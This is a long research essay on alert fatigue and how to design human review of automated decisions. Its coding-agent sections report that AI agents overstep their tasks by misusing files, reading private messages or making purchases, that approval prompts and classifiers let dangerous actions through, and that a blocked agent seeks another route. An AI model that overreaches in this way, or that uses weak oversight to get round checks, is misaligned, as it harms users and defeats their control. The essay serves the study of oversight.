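Hospitals have long experience with alarm fatigue, in which people respond more weakly or slowly to alerts after many that needed no action. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (Shah and Senapati, 2026) cites research in which only 10–20% of clinical alarms required intervention. An intensive care unit may have hundreds of alarms a day. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recorded 98 serious alarm-related events between 2009 and 2012, 80 of them fatal. The US Food and Drug Administration counted 566 alarm-related deaths from 2005 to 2010.

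These counts are old and don't show how many deaths fatigue caused. In one analysis of heart-monitoring incidents, about 47% involved human errors such as flat batteries, badly connected leads and communication failures, some of which can stop an alarm from sounding.

Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026) report in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* that clinicians override more than 90% of warnings about drug interactions. They also cite a British primary care study in which higher alert volumes went with higher override rates. Alarm fatigue would produce that association, but the 90% figure alone is weak evidence of it. If nine in ten warnings don't matter for the patient concerned, a careful doctor will override nine in ten. If doctors responded less and less to the warnings that do matter, that would be evidence of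 fatigue.

Researchers have seldom measured alarm fatigue directly. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found 27 ways of measuring it. Sixteen were questionnaires, and six were observations or direct measurements such as response times. Some studies found more fatigue among experienced staff and others found less. The hospital evidence suggests that useless alarms are common and that staff find them exhausting, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much the catch rate falls with each additional false alarm.

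Interviews give a better idea of how people become less responsive to alerts. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals. The doctors failed to notice some alerts. They recognised others by a title or colour and closed them without reading the text, which one doctor compared to a game of "whack-a-mole". Some alerts were tiring because they took so much effort to interpret. Others were badly timed, such as a reminder about resuscitation plans that appeared when one doctor opened a patient's chart for another purpose. A stricter threshold would reduce irrelevant alerts, but it would not make a badly placed alert easier to see or a confusing one easier to understand.

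Some of the doctors became more careful after making an error or changing roles, but they went back to clicking through alerts once nothing had gone wrong for a while.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software and run commands on the user's computer. Many agents ask for permission before they change a file or run a command. A permission prompt works like an alert with a very low positive predictive value, because almost every request is harmless. Users therefore get into the habit of clicking "yes", which developers call approval fatigue.

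Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. As with doctors' overrides, a high approval rate may be correct when most requests are safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse some things, though a plan may give them more to disagree with than a permission prompt does.

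Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, it swapped a clearly dangerous command into one permission prompt and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which also lets the agent work longer without stopping. The testers worked in a prepared environment with none of their own files at risk, so developers protecting real projects might catch more. Anthropic also doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the fall from 17% to 5% reflects who was still being tested. The decline is consistent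 with the vigilance experiments, but the exact rates may not apply outside the study.

Independent evidence supports the general picture. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate how careful they are, so the true figures may be worse. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which suggests that many grade the prompts themselves.

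Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision (some reports involved both). For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains. The reports show that a prompt can fail even when someone reads it, but not how often review fails, because people post such reports when something has gone wrong.

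### Grading and limiting alerts

Graded alerts keep a few strong warnings from getting lost among many weak ones. With the loose threshold, the office gets the same 316 alerts as with the strict one, 38% of which are real errors, plus another 824, of which only 5% are real errors. If all 1,140 look the same, caseworkers learn that alerts are usually wrong. The office could instead hold the letter for each of the 316 alerts and put the other 824 on a list to check in quiet hours. Checking the whole list would still take 137 hours to find 40 errors, so staff might check only the refusals on it.

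Shah and Senapati propose a similar arrangement for hospitals. Only life-threatening events would go straight to staff members' phones, and minor alarms would sound only after a delay, to give brief disturbances time to pass. They warn that badly chosen settings could produce too few alarms. Their full framework is untested, as they note, so the case for grading alerts still rests mainly on the arithmetic.

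Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer to explore how many requests one should receive. The reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. The test set contained 125 actions by a coding agent. When the agent's guard referred all of them to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it referred 64%, the best share for this reviewer, 42% got through. For a reviewer who could handle 50 requests before becoming less reliable, the best share was 72%.

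Turan assumed that reviewers tire, so the simulation can't prove that they do. It shows that if they do, sending them less can be safer than sending them everything. Real reviewers may also be far from perfect even before they tire, as Anthropic's testers were.

The EEMUA 191 guide and the ISA-18.2 standard, which chemical plants and refineries commonly follow, treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one control-room operator and about two every ten minutes as the most the operator can manage. They also recommend giving top priority to only about 5% of alarms. In the benefits office, checking one alert takes ten minutes, so a caseworker who received one every ten minutes would have no time for other work. The office can instead base its limit on the time it has for checking. In 60 hours a month, it can check 360 alerts, which is enough for the strict threshold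 but less than a third of what the loose one produces. This limit doesn't determine which alerts to drop, and a manager could meet it by silencing useful ones.

### Interrupting less and explaining more

Cutting the number of interruptions may not help if people keep approving the requests that remain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied each action. Another group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things.

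The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people with rules blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the group that saw every prompt. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 20 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 32. Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and they approved two in three of the overreaching actions the agent asked about, so automatic approval was not the main reason they blocked fewer. Yan assigned people to groups at random at first but later recruited extra participants only for the rules group, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

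Fewer false alarms did not lead to better responses in a third group in the same study. For this group, a language model allowed eight actions itself and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. This meant that 70% of the group's prompts deserved a refusal, compared with 39% in the group that saw everything. Yet participants blocked 54% of the overreach, slightly less than the 60% in the other group. With so few prompts and no feedback, they had little chance to learn that most prompts deserved suspicion. Some of the actions also looked helpful, and most people allowed the agent to call the airport. People probably need time to notice a better positive predictive value, or need to be told the figure, before they change what they do.

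Alerts can also explain why an action matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each judge 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user wants the auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file, which sounds harmless, but the agent built that file from the raw invoices.

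With a plain prompt, volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. A fourth version arranged the same facts as the log around one sentence stating the combined effect, and volunteers who saw it approved 24.2%. After adjustment, approval was 7.9 points lower with this version than with the log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Giving people the relevant facts therefore has better support than any particular way of summarising them.

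The consequence sentence doubled median decision time, from 16 seconds with the plain prompt to 33, and lowered approval of harmless requests from 91.7% to 85.8%. Because half of the requests were unsafe, the experiment doesn't show whether people would still read such a sentence after a hundred harmless requests.

For a caseworker, "possible data mismatch" is a poor alert. "The payslip shows half the income used in this decision, and at that income the claimant qualifies" is better because it gives them something specific to check and a reason to check it. Such an alert is different from a statement of doubt in the decision itself, which claimants may also read.

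### Automated screening

Another program can deal with most false alarms before a person sees them. Claude Code's automated check lets the agent freely read files and edit those inside the project, and sends riskier actions to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks them. The classifier's fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flagged.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overstepping ones. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous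 but misclassified it as one the user had consented to.

The trade-off between misses and false alarms is the same as in the benefits office, but false alarms do less harm here, which justifies a lower threshold for blocking. When the classifier blocks a harmless action, the agent usually finds another way to do the job without interrupting anyone.

In the trial with 1,053 testers, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that testers approved and allowed only six that testers blocked. But Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check and the testers would each have blocked, and a check that blocked everything would have stopped 100% of the dangerous ones. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

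The office could use a second program to re-examine flagged decisions and pass on only those that still look wrong. This works best if the second program uses different evidence, such as tax records, because a program that misreads payslips in the same way as the original system will clear the same errors.

Zhong and colleagues suggest moving the human check to the end of the job. They built a file system that keeps an agent's changes provisional until the user has reviewed them all at once. It requires approval in advance only for sensitive access, such as reading a password file. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

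A benefits office could hold its refusal letters overnight in the same way, so the second program has time to check them and a caseworker can withdraw the wrong ones before they go out. Payments are harder to take back, so the office would need to check large ones before it releases the money.

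## Showing uncertainty and possible error in each output

At either threshold the alerts miss some errors, which reach the caseworker on decision sheets that look like all the others. The office can change the sheet itself, so that it shows how likely the decision is to be wrong or which part of it to doubt. Suppose the system refuses a claim after reading an income of 1,900 a month from a payslip. The sheet could show any of these:

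| Device | What the caseworker sees |
|---|---|
| Numerical confidence | "Refuse. Confidence: 84%" |
| Verbal hedge | "I'm not sure, but this claim probably doesn't qualify." |
| Marked passage | The income figure in orange, as the least certain part of the decision |
| Explanation | "The claimant's income is above the limit for a household of two." |
| Link to evidence | A link that opens the payslip at the line the system used |
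| Declining to answer | "No decision. A caseworker should decide this claim." |

A display helps caseworkers catch errors only if it makes wrong decisions look different from right ones or makes decisions easier to check. It can be accurate about the system as a whole and still do neither.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the output is right. If the system gives 100 decisions a confidence of 90% and 90 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. The office can test this on claims that experienced staff have already decided afresh. It can group the claims by the system's stated confidence and count the errors in each group. High-confidence groups need to be large because errors in them should be rare. A hundred decisions with a confidence of 99% should include about one error, and finding three would be only weak evidence that the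 score is too high.

A well-calibrated score may still fail to separate right decisions from wrong ones. Suppose three suppliers each offer a confidence score for the same 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong:

| Supplier | Stated confidence | Decisions | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 10,000 | 200 | 98% |
| B | 99.5% | 9,000 | 45 | 99.5% |
| B | 84.5% | 1,000 | 155 | 84.5% |
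| C | 100% | 9,000 | 45 | 99.5% |
| C | 99% | 1,000 | 155 | 84.5% |

Supplier A's and Supplier B's scores are both perfectly calibrated, but A's doesn't help a caseworker choose which files to open, while B's puts 155 of the 200 errors into a tenth of the files. Supplier C's score is badly calibrated, since decisions with a confidence of 99% are wrong more than 15% of the time, but it sorts the files exactly as well as B's. The office could correct C's labels after an audit, whereas no relabelling would make A's score useful.

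A single grade for a confidence score can hide this difference. The Brier score, a common one, is the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated confidence and *o* is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. It breaks down into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − separation + *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the overall error rate, so the last part is 0.0196 for every supplier. A has no calibration error and no separation, so its Brier score is 0.0196. Separation lowers B's score by 0.0020, to 0.0176. It lowers C's by the same amount, but calibration error adds 0.0021, bringing C to 0.0197. A buyer who compared only Brier scores would rank A slightly above C, even though A's confidence score is useless. It is better to ask each supplier how many of the errors fall in the least confident tenth of decisions.

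Calibration can also hold on average but fail for a particular group. The office's approvals are right about 99% of the time and its refusals about 88%. A's label of 98% is therefore roughly correct for approvals but almost ten points too high for refusals.

### How people use confidence scores and hedges

A confidence score also has to change what people do. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering law-school admission questions. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer with its confidence were right 89% of the time. Since the people working alone saw neither the AI's answer nor its confidence, this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from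 the confidence score.

Of the 90 participants who mentioned the figure when describing their approach, 27% had made up their own cut-off above which they tended to accept the answer, usually between 80% and 100%. A caseworker with a cut-off of 80% would accept all 10,000 of Supplier B's decisions, including the 1,000 that contain most of the errors. In an office where the system is nearly always right, 84.5% is a low score, but it doesn't look low. "About 15 in 100 decisions like this are wrong" might be clearer, and the office, rather than each caseworker, could set the cut-off for checking.

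Confidence scores from different systems may not be comparable. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with AI programs from various developers. The players gave their own answer first, then saw answers from two programs, each with a confidence score and an explanation. One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One program answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87%. When players relied on the scores to choose an answer, they were right 52.3% of the time, but this is a rough figure because they did so in only 2.2% of their decisions. A benefits office would have the same problem if one program read payslips, another checked tenancy agreements and each reported confidence on its own scale.

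People may also give a machine's stated confidence less weight than their own experience of it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which stated confidence influenced whether people believed the AI was correct, but the accuracy they observed had more effect on whether they accepted its answers. A caseworker who has just seen 60 correct decisions in a row may accept the next one regardless of the confidence shown beside it.

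The same paper describes an experiment on verbal hedges, in which Kim and colleagues compared a chatbot's confident answers with answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure". The hedges made users less confident in the answers and less likely to accept them. This helps only when the answer is wrong, and does harm otherwise, so the value of a hedge depends on which answers carry it. If each hedge prompts a ten-minute check, hedging all 10,000 decisions would require almost 1,700 hours of checking a month. Hedging only the 1,000 that Supplier B's score marks as doubtful would require 167 hours and cover 155 of the 200 errors.

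A language model may say "I'm not sure" even when its answers are no less accurate than usual. The office should therefore test hedges as it tests numerical estimates of uncertainty, by collecting the decisions that contain the phrase and counting how many are wrong. If the share is close to the 2% error rate for all decisions, the phrase doesn't help staff identify likely errors.

### Warnings that never change

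A general disclaimer, such as "Automated decisions may contain errors", puts the same hedge on every output. Like Supplier A's score, it is true but doesn't help anyone choose which file to check. People who read and believe it still have to find the errors themselves.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 programmers, who each used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others it contained a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic checks. On the remaining two, the defect made the checks fail, with a comment that exposed the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were told at the start that the checks covered only basic functionality and that passing them did not guarantee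 correct code.

The participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results. They missed the other 43, and for 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. After the first three tasks, they saw their results. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%, but their confidence did not become a noticeably better guide to whether the code was correct.

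Most of the people who missed defects had looked for them. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but often they did the wrong thing, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the defective code that added up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. Participants produced evidence capable of exposing the defect in 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. A sheet that tells caseworkers to "check carefully" may therefore lead to more checking without catching more errors, whereas "check whether this payslip covers two weeks or a month" tells them what to look for.

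How thoroughly participants thought they had checked was a better guide to whether they had fixed a defect than how confident they felt. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost one point higher, out of five, on the task where they succeeded. People also spent longer on the defects they fixed, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for those they missed, though some of the extra time probably went on the repair.

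A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came on the task straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These numbers are very small. The 24 tasks came from twelve people and the 11 from six, and two more successes would have raised the lower rate from 9% to 27%. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Over the whole study, participants fixed about four in ten silent defects whether or not they had already met a visible failure in that round. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It resembles what the Australian junior doctors said about becoming careful after a mistake and then gradually returning to their old habits. If the result holds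 up, seeing an obvious error in the morning will do little to help a caseworker notice a silent one that afternoon.

The study can't show whether the opening warning helped, because everyone received it. It does show that people who are accurately warned about a check can still miss most of the errors it misses. The students in the 1999 flight experiment also knew their aid was imperfect but still followed most of its wrong directives. A disclaimer may have legal uses, but an office shouldn't count it as a safeguard against errors.

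### Explanations and the cost of checking

Bansal and colleagues added two kinds of explanation to some participants' screens and found that neither significantly improved on showing the AI's confidence. Designers have long hoped that explanations would expose errors, since the reasons given for a wrong answer shouldn't make sense. For the beer and book reviews, the AI highlighted the words that had most influenced its answer. For the law-school questions, participants read a short written argument. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people with explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could see its mistakes there for themselves.

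In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that explanations had failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. They asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the route to it drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

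In the first experiment, with 340 people, the drawn route made no difference on small mazes or on medium ones, where the researchers had expected it to help. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Checking whether a line crosses a wall is much easier than solving a maze that size. In later experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to check and when a correct answer earned them more money.

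This fits the rule that a check is worth making when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the effort it takes. A good explanation makes a check easier and more likely to reveal an error. The drawn route did both. Highlighting words in a beer review does neither very well, because the reader still has to read the rest to know whether the reviewer liked the beer. Only 2% of people answering law-school questions said they used the explanation to check the AI's answer, a smaller share than for the reviews.

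Mazes are an unusually favourable case, however, because every wrong route contained a visible mistake, and a person who followed the whole line could be certain of finding it. If the benefits system misreads a payslip, its explanation can follow logically from the wrong figure. A caseworker who reads "The claimant's income is above the limit" will see no mistake in the reasoning, and she has to open the payslip to find the error.

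#### Two medical experiments from 2026

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in its final form in August 2026, compared four ways of presenting an AI's answer. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two. The table gives the change in people's accuracy with the AI's help, in percentage points:

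| What people saw with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| A heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| A written explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation had the largest effect in both directions. It often cited features that were ambiguous or only partly present, such as a slight mismatch between the two halves of a mole, but rarely described features that were not there. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may also have given it a confident tone.

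On average, the written explanation still helped more, raising accuracy by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the confidence figure alone. Relative to the confidence figure, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong, so it would be better on average whenever the AI erred on fewer than about 42% of cases. But someone diagnosing a mole needs help with every case, whereas a caseworker reviewing the system's decisions adds almost nothing on the 98% that are already right. Her work matters on the other 2%, where a persuasive explanation does the most damage. An explanation that suits someone making a decision may therefore be wrong for someone checking one.

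In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed in diagnoses for a wider range of skin diseases. The AI raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by about 21 points, and its wrong answers barely affected them. This is weak evidence that they resist AI errors, because they were right only 11.5% of the time without help and so had little accuracy to lose. A comparison with 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the physicians did on the same task, is more convincing. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu's interpretation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

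In the other experiment, explanations seemed to help experts correct a model. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group shown the reasoning was 12.2 points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than the group shown a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

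The figures for wrong diagnoses don't support that conclusion very well. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the diagnosis alone. Part of the overall 7.2-point advantage, possibly as much as five points, came from the model itself, which was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. The reasoning group still did better in an analysis that adjusted for whether the model was right, so the format itself may have helped. But when the researchers kept only cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant effect of the reasoning.

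The list of five diagnoses led to much worse results when the model was wrong. When its first diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else. Shi's raters also made poor use of alternatives when the model's preferred answer was wrong. An office that adds "other possible decisions" to its sheets to make caseworkers more open-minded could make them less so.

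Differences in how hard the outputs are to check explain much of this disagreement. Anyone can easily check a drawn route. A physician who knows the disease can easily check a paragraph about a skin lesion, but a layperson finds it almost impossible and can only judge whether the paragraph sounds right. The results of *Looks Fine to Me* fit this explanation, since the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and the six beginners 17%. It doesn't explain everything, because the radiologists were experts too and still followed about three in ten wrong diagnoses.

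### Marked passages and links to evidence

If the effort of checking matters most, the office should help the caseworker find the doubtful fact quickly, which a mark can do. In one version of the maze task, the suggested route turned blue after crossing a wall, so nobody had to search for the mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues could colour the line because they knew where each error was. A working system has to estimate which figure is most doubtful, and it may mark the wrong one.

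Marks can also draw attention away from the rest of the page. Some of Bansal's participants used the highlighted words to get through the reviews faster. A reader who stopped after a highlighted first sentence full of praise could miss a complaint at the end. The breast-screening readers missed more of the cancers that the AI had not marked. Similarly, an orange income figure on a decision sheet might lead a caseworker to verify the income and skip the household size. The office could test for this by checking whether staff catch fewer errors in unmarked fields after it introduces the marks.

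A link to evidence lets the caseworker check the decision against something the system did not write. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinise chatbot conversations, cites research in which access to sources may have helped people identify wrong answers. It also cites research in which citations increased trust even when the sources only weakly supported the answers. Both findings could be true if some people open the source and others take its presence as proof. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed someone who started checking an AI's work properly only after it cited an article that did not exist.

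In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament, players had the evidence in the question's clues. They were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the AI's explanation cited specific clues. However, players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording, whereas coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right. The tournament was observational, so programs that cited clues may have been better in other ways.

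For the benefits office, the link should open the payslip at the exact line and show the system's reading beside it. A caseworker can then see in a few seconds that "1,900" is the total for the year so far. If the link opened a 40-page file or the regulation on income limits, the output would look just as well supported, but she would have to do nearly all the checking herself. Even the exact line can mislead if the system has chosen the wrong document, so someone still needs to ask what is missing when a claim is complicated.

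### Declining to answer

The system can also withhold its answer when the risk of error is high, which researchers call abstention. Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, tested this on programs that use an ultrasound video to estimate the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Two existing programs were off by more than six percentage points on average, and both tended to overestimate low values, which makes a weak heart look healthier than it is. The researchers trained another program to predict the size of each scan's error and withhold the estimate when the predicted error exceeded a threshold.

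A stricter threshold leaves more scans without an estimate but should make the remaining estimates more accurate. The estimates that one program kept had an error of about 5.0 points, averaged over all possible thresholds, compared with 6.6 points for all its videos. The first figure comes from a smaller test set, so the comparison is approximate. The gain is modest because the error predictor makes mistakes. Some wrong estimates with low predicted error will pass any threshold loose enough for the system to be useful.

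A chatbot may know a great deal and still guess when it should decline to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on a test of factual knowledge. Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right, so it doesn't measure how often the model guesses at the rest.

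Suppose one model can answer 60 questions in 100 correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest. It gives 24 wrong answers, so 71% of its answers are right. Another model can answer only 50 correctly but guesses on 4% of the rest. It gives two wrong answers, so 96% of its answers are right. An office that has staff to deal with unanswered questions might prefer the second model. If nobody will follow them up, the choice is harder, because the second model leaves 48 people in 100 without an answer.

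Suppose the benefits system used Supplier B's score to pick out the 1,000 least certain claims and left them to caseworkers. The 9,000 decisions it still made would contain 45 errors. If caseworkers got 5% of the others wrong, they would add 50 errors, for a total of 95 instead of 200. Claims that are hard for the system are probably harder than average for people too, so 5% may be too optimistic. Leaving these claims to caseworkers produces fewer errors than issuing the system's decisions unreviewed, as long as caseworkers get fewer than 15.5% of them wrong. If reviewers would otherwise have caught 40% of the system's errors on these claims, caseworkers would need to get fewer than 9.3% wrong.

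Declining to answer has an advantage over showing a low confidence score, because the caseworker never sees the wrong answer and can't start from it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes a milder proposal from Xu, that health chatbots should sometimes show the answer but tell people, "You should not rely heavily on this answer."

The 45 remaining errors become harder to find, since caseworkers may assume that the system would have declined to decide any claim it was likely to get wrong. The claims it declines to decide may also come from the same kinds of people each month. In Kabra's study, both programs did poorly on low-quality images and on scans made with a contrast agent. A benefits system might regularly decline to decide claims with handwritten payslips. People in casual work would then wait longest for their money unless the office set aside enough staff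 time to decide those claims as quickly as the rest.

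## Arranging human review so that it catches errors

A caseworker's review is the last chance to correct a decision before the letter goes out, and the office first has to decide what the review should achieve. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, propose that review succeeds if the person and the machine together do better than the machine alone, or no worse than the person alone.

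A review can meet one criterion and fail the other. At the benefits office, the system gets 2% of claims wrong and caseworkers deciding by hand get 5% wrong, which is 200 and 500 wrong decisions a month. A review that left 400 would meet the second criterion but fail the first, because sending out the system's decisions unread would leave only 200. The second criterion suits a hospital where a doctor would make the diagnosis anyway and the question is whether adding an AI does harm. An office that already relies on its system needs to meet the first. If a fault raised the system's error rate to 10%, the second would become the harder one to meet, because it would still require fewer than 500 errors a month while the first would require fewer than 1,000.

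### When review raises accuracy

Reviewers remove some errors and add others. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the reviewers' catch rate and *f* their false rejection rate. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part is the errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the correct outputs that they spoil. Review raises accuracy only if the total is smaller than *e*, which means

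*f* < *e* × *c* / (1 − *e*)

At the office's 2% error rate, caseworkers who catch 75% of errors correct 150 decisions a month. Their review reduces the total number of errors only if they wrongly overturn fewer than 150 of the 9,800 correct decisions, or about 1.5%. If they overturned 3%, or 294, the office would send out 344 wrong decisions instead of the 200 it would send out without review. If the system erred on 10% of claims, the same caseworkers could wrongly overturn up to about 8.3% of its correct decisions before the review added more errors than it removed.

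Put another way, *c* / *f* must exceed (1 − *e*) / *e*. When the error rate is 2%, a caseworker must be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. At 10%, the ratio must be more than nine. People in experiments can fall well short of the required ratio. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time, so participants needed a ratio above three. Their overrides were more than twice as likely to add an error as to correct one, which puts the ratio below 1.5. Different ways of presenting the advice changed how often people followed it but not how well they told good advice from bad. A design that only makes caseworkers more willing to disagree could therefore raise both rates and leave the office no better off.

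A caseworker who decided every claim from scratch and always preferred her own answer would also fail the test, because the office would then have her 5% error rate. She needs stronger evidence to overturn a decision than to let it stand, such as a document in the file that contradicts it.

The formula assumes a choice between two answers, so that rejecting the wrong one always leaves the right one. When there are many possible answers, as in a medical diagnosis, a reviewer can reject one mistake and make another. The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful.

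### Who reviews, and which claims

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends choosing reviewers who have the expertise to judge the output and who don't benefit from approving it. A caseworker with a target for closed claims does benefit, because approving a decision closes the claim and overturning it makes more work. The paper also recommends that reviewers keep doing the underlying task without AI, so that they keep the skill they need for checking. If each caseworker decided a few claims a month by hand, the office would also get independent decisions to compare with the system's.

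The choice of claims matters at least as much. Suppose caseworkers catch 40% of the errors in both refusals and approvals:

| | Refusals | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per month | 1,040 | 8,960 |
| Wrong decisions | 120 | 80 |
| Errors corrected | 48 | 32 |
| False rejection rate must be below | 5.2% | 0.36% |
| Checking time at ten minutes each | 173 hours | 1,493 hours |

Taking harm into account widens the gap. A caseworker who wrongly overturns a refusal pays someone who doesn't qualify, while one who wrongly overturns an approval takes money from someone who does. If the second mistake does five times as much harm, the limit rises to 26% for refusals and falls to 0.07% for approvals. Caseworkers reviewing approvals could then wrongly overturn only about six a month before the review did more harm than good.

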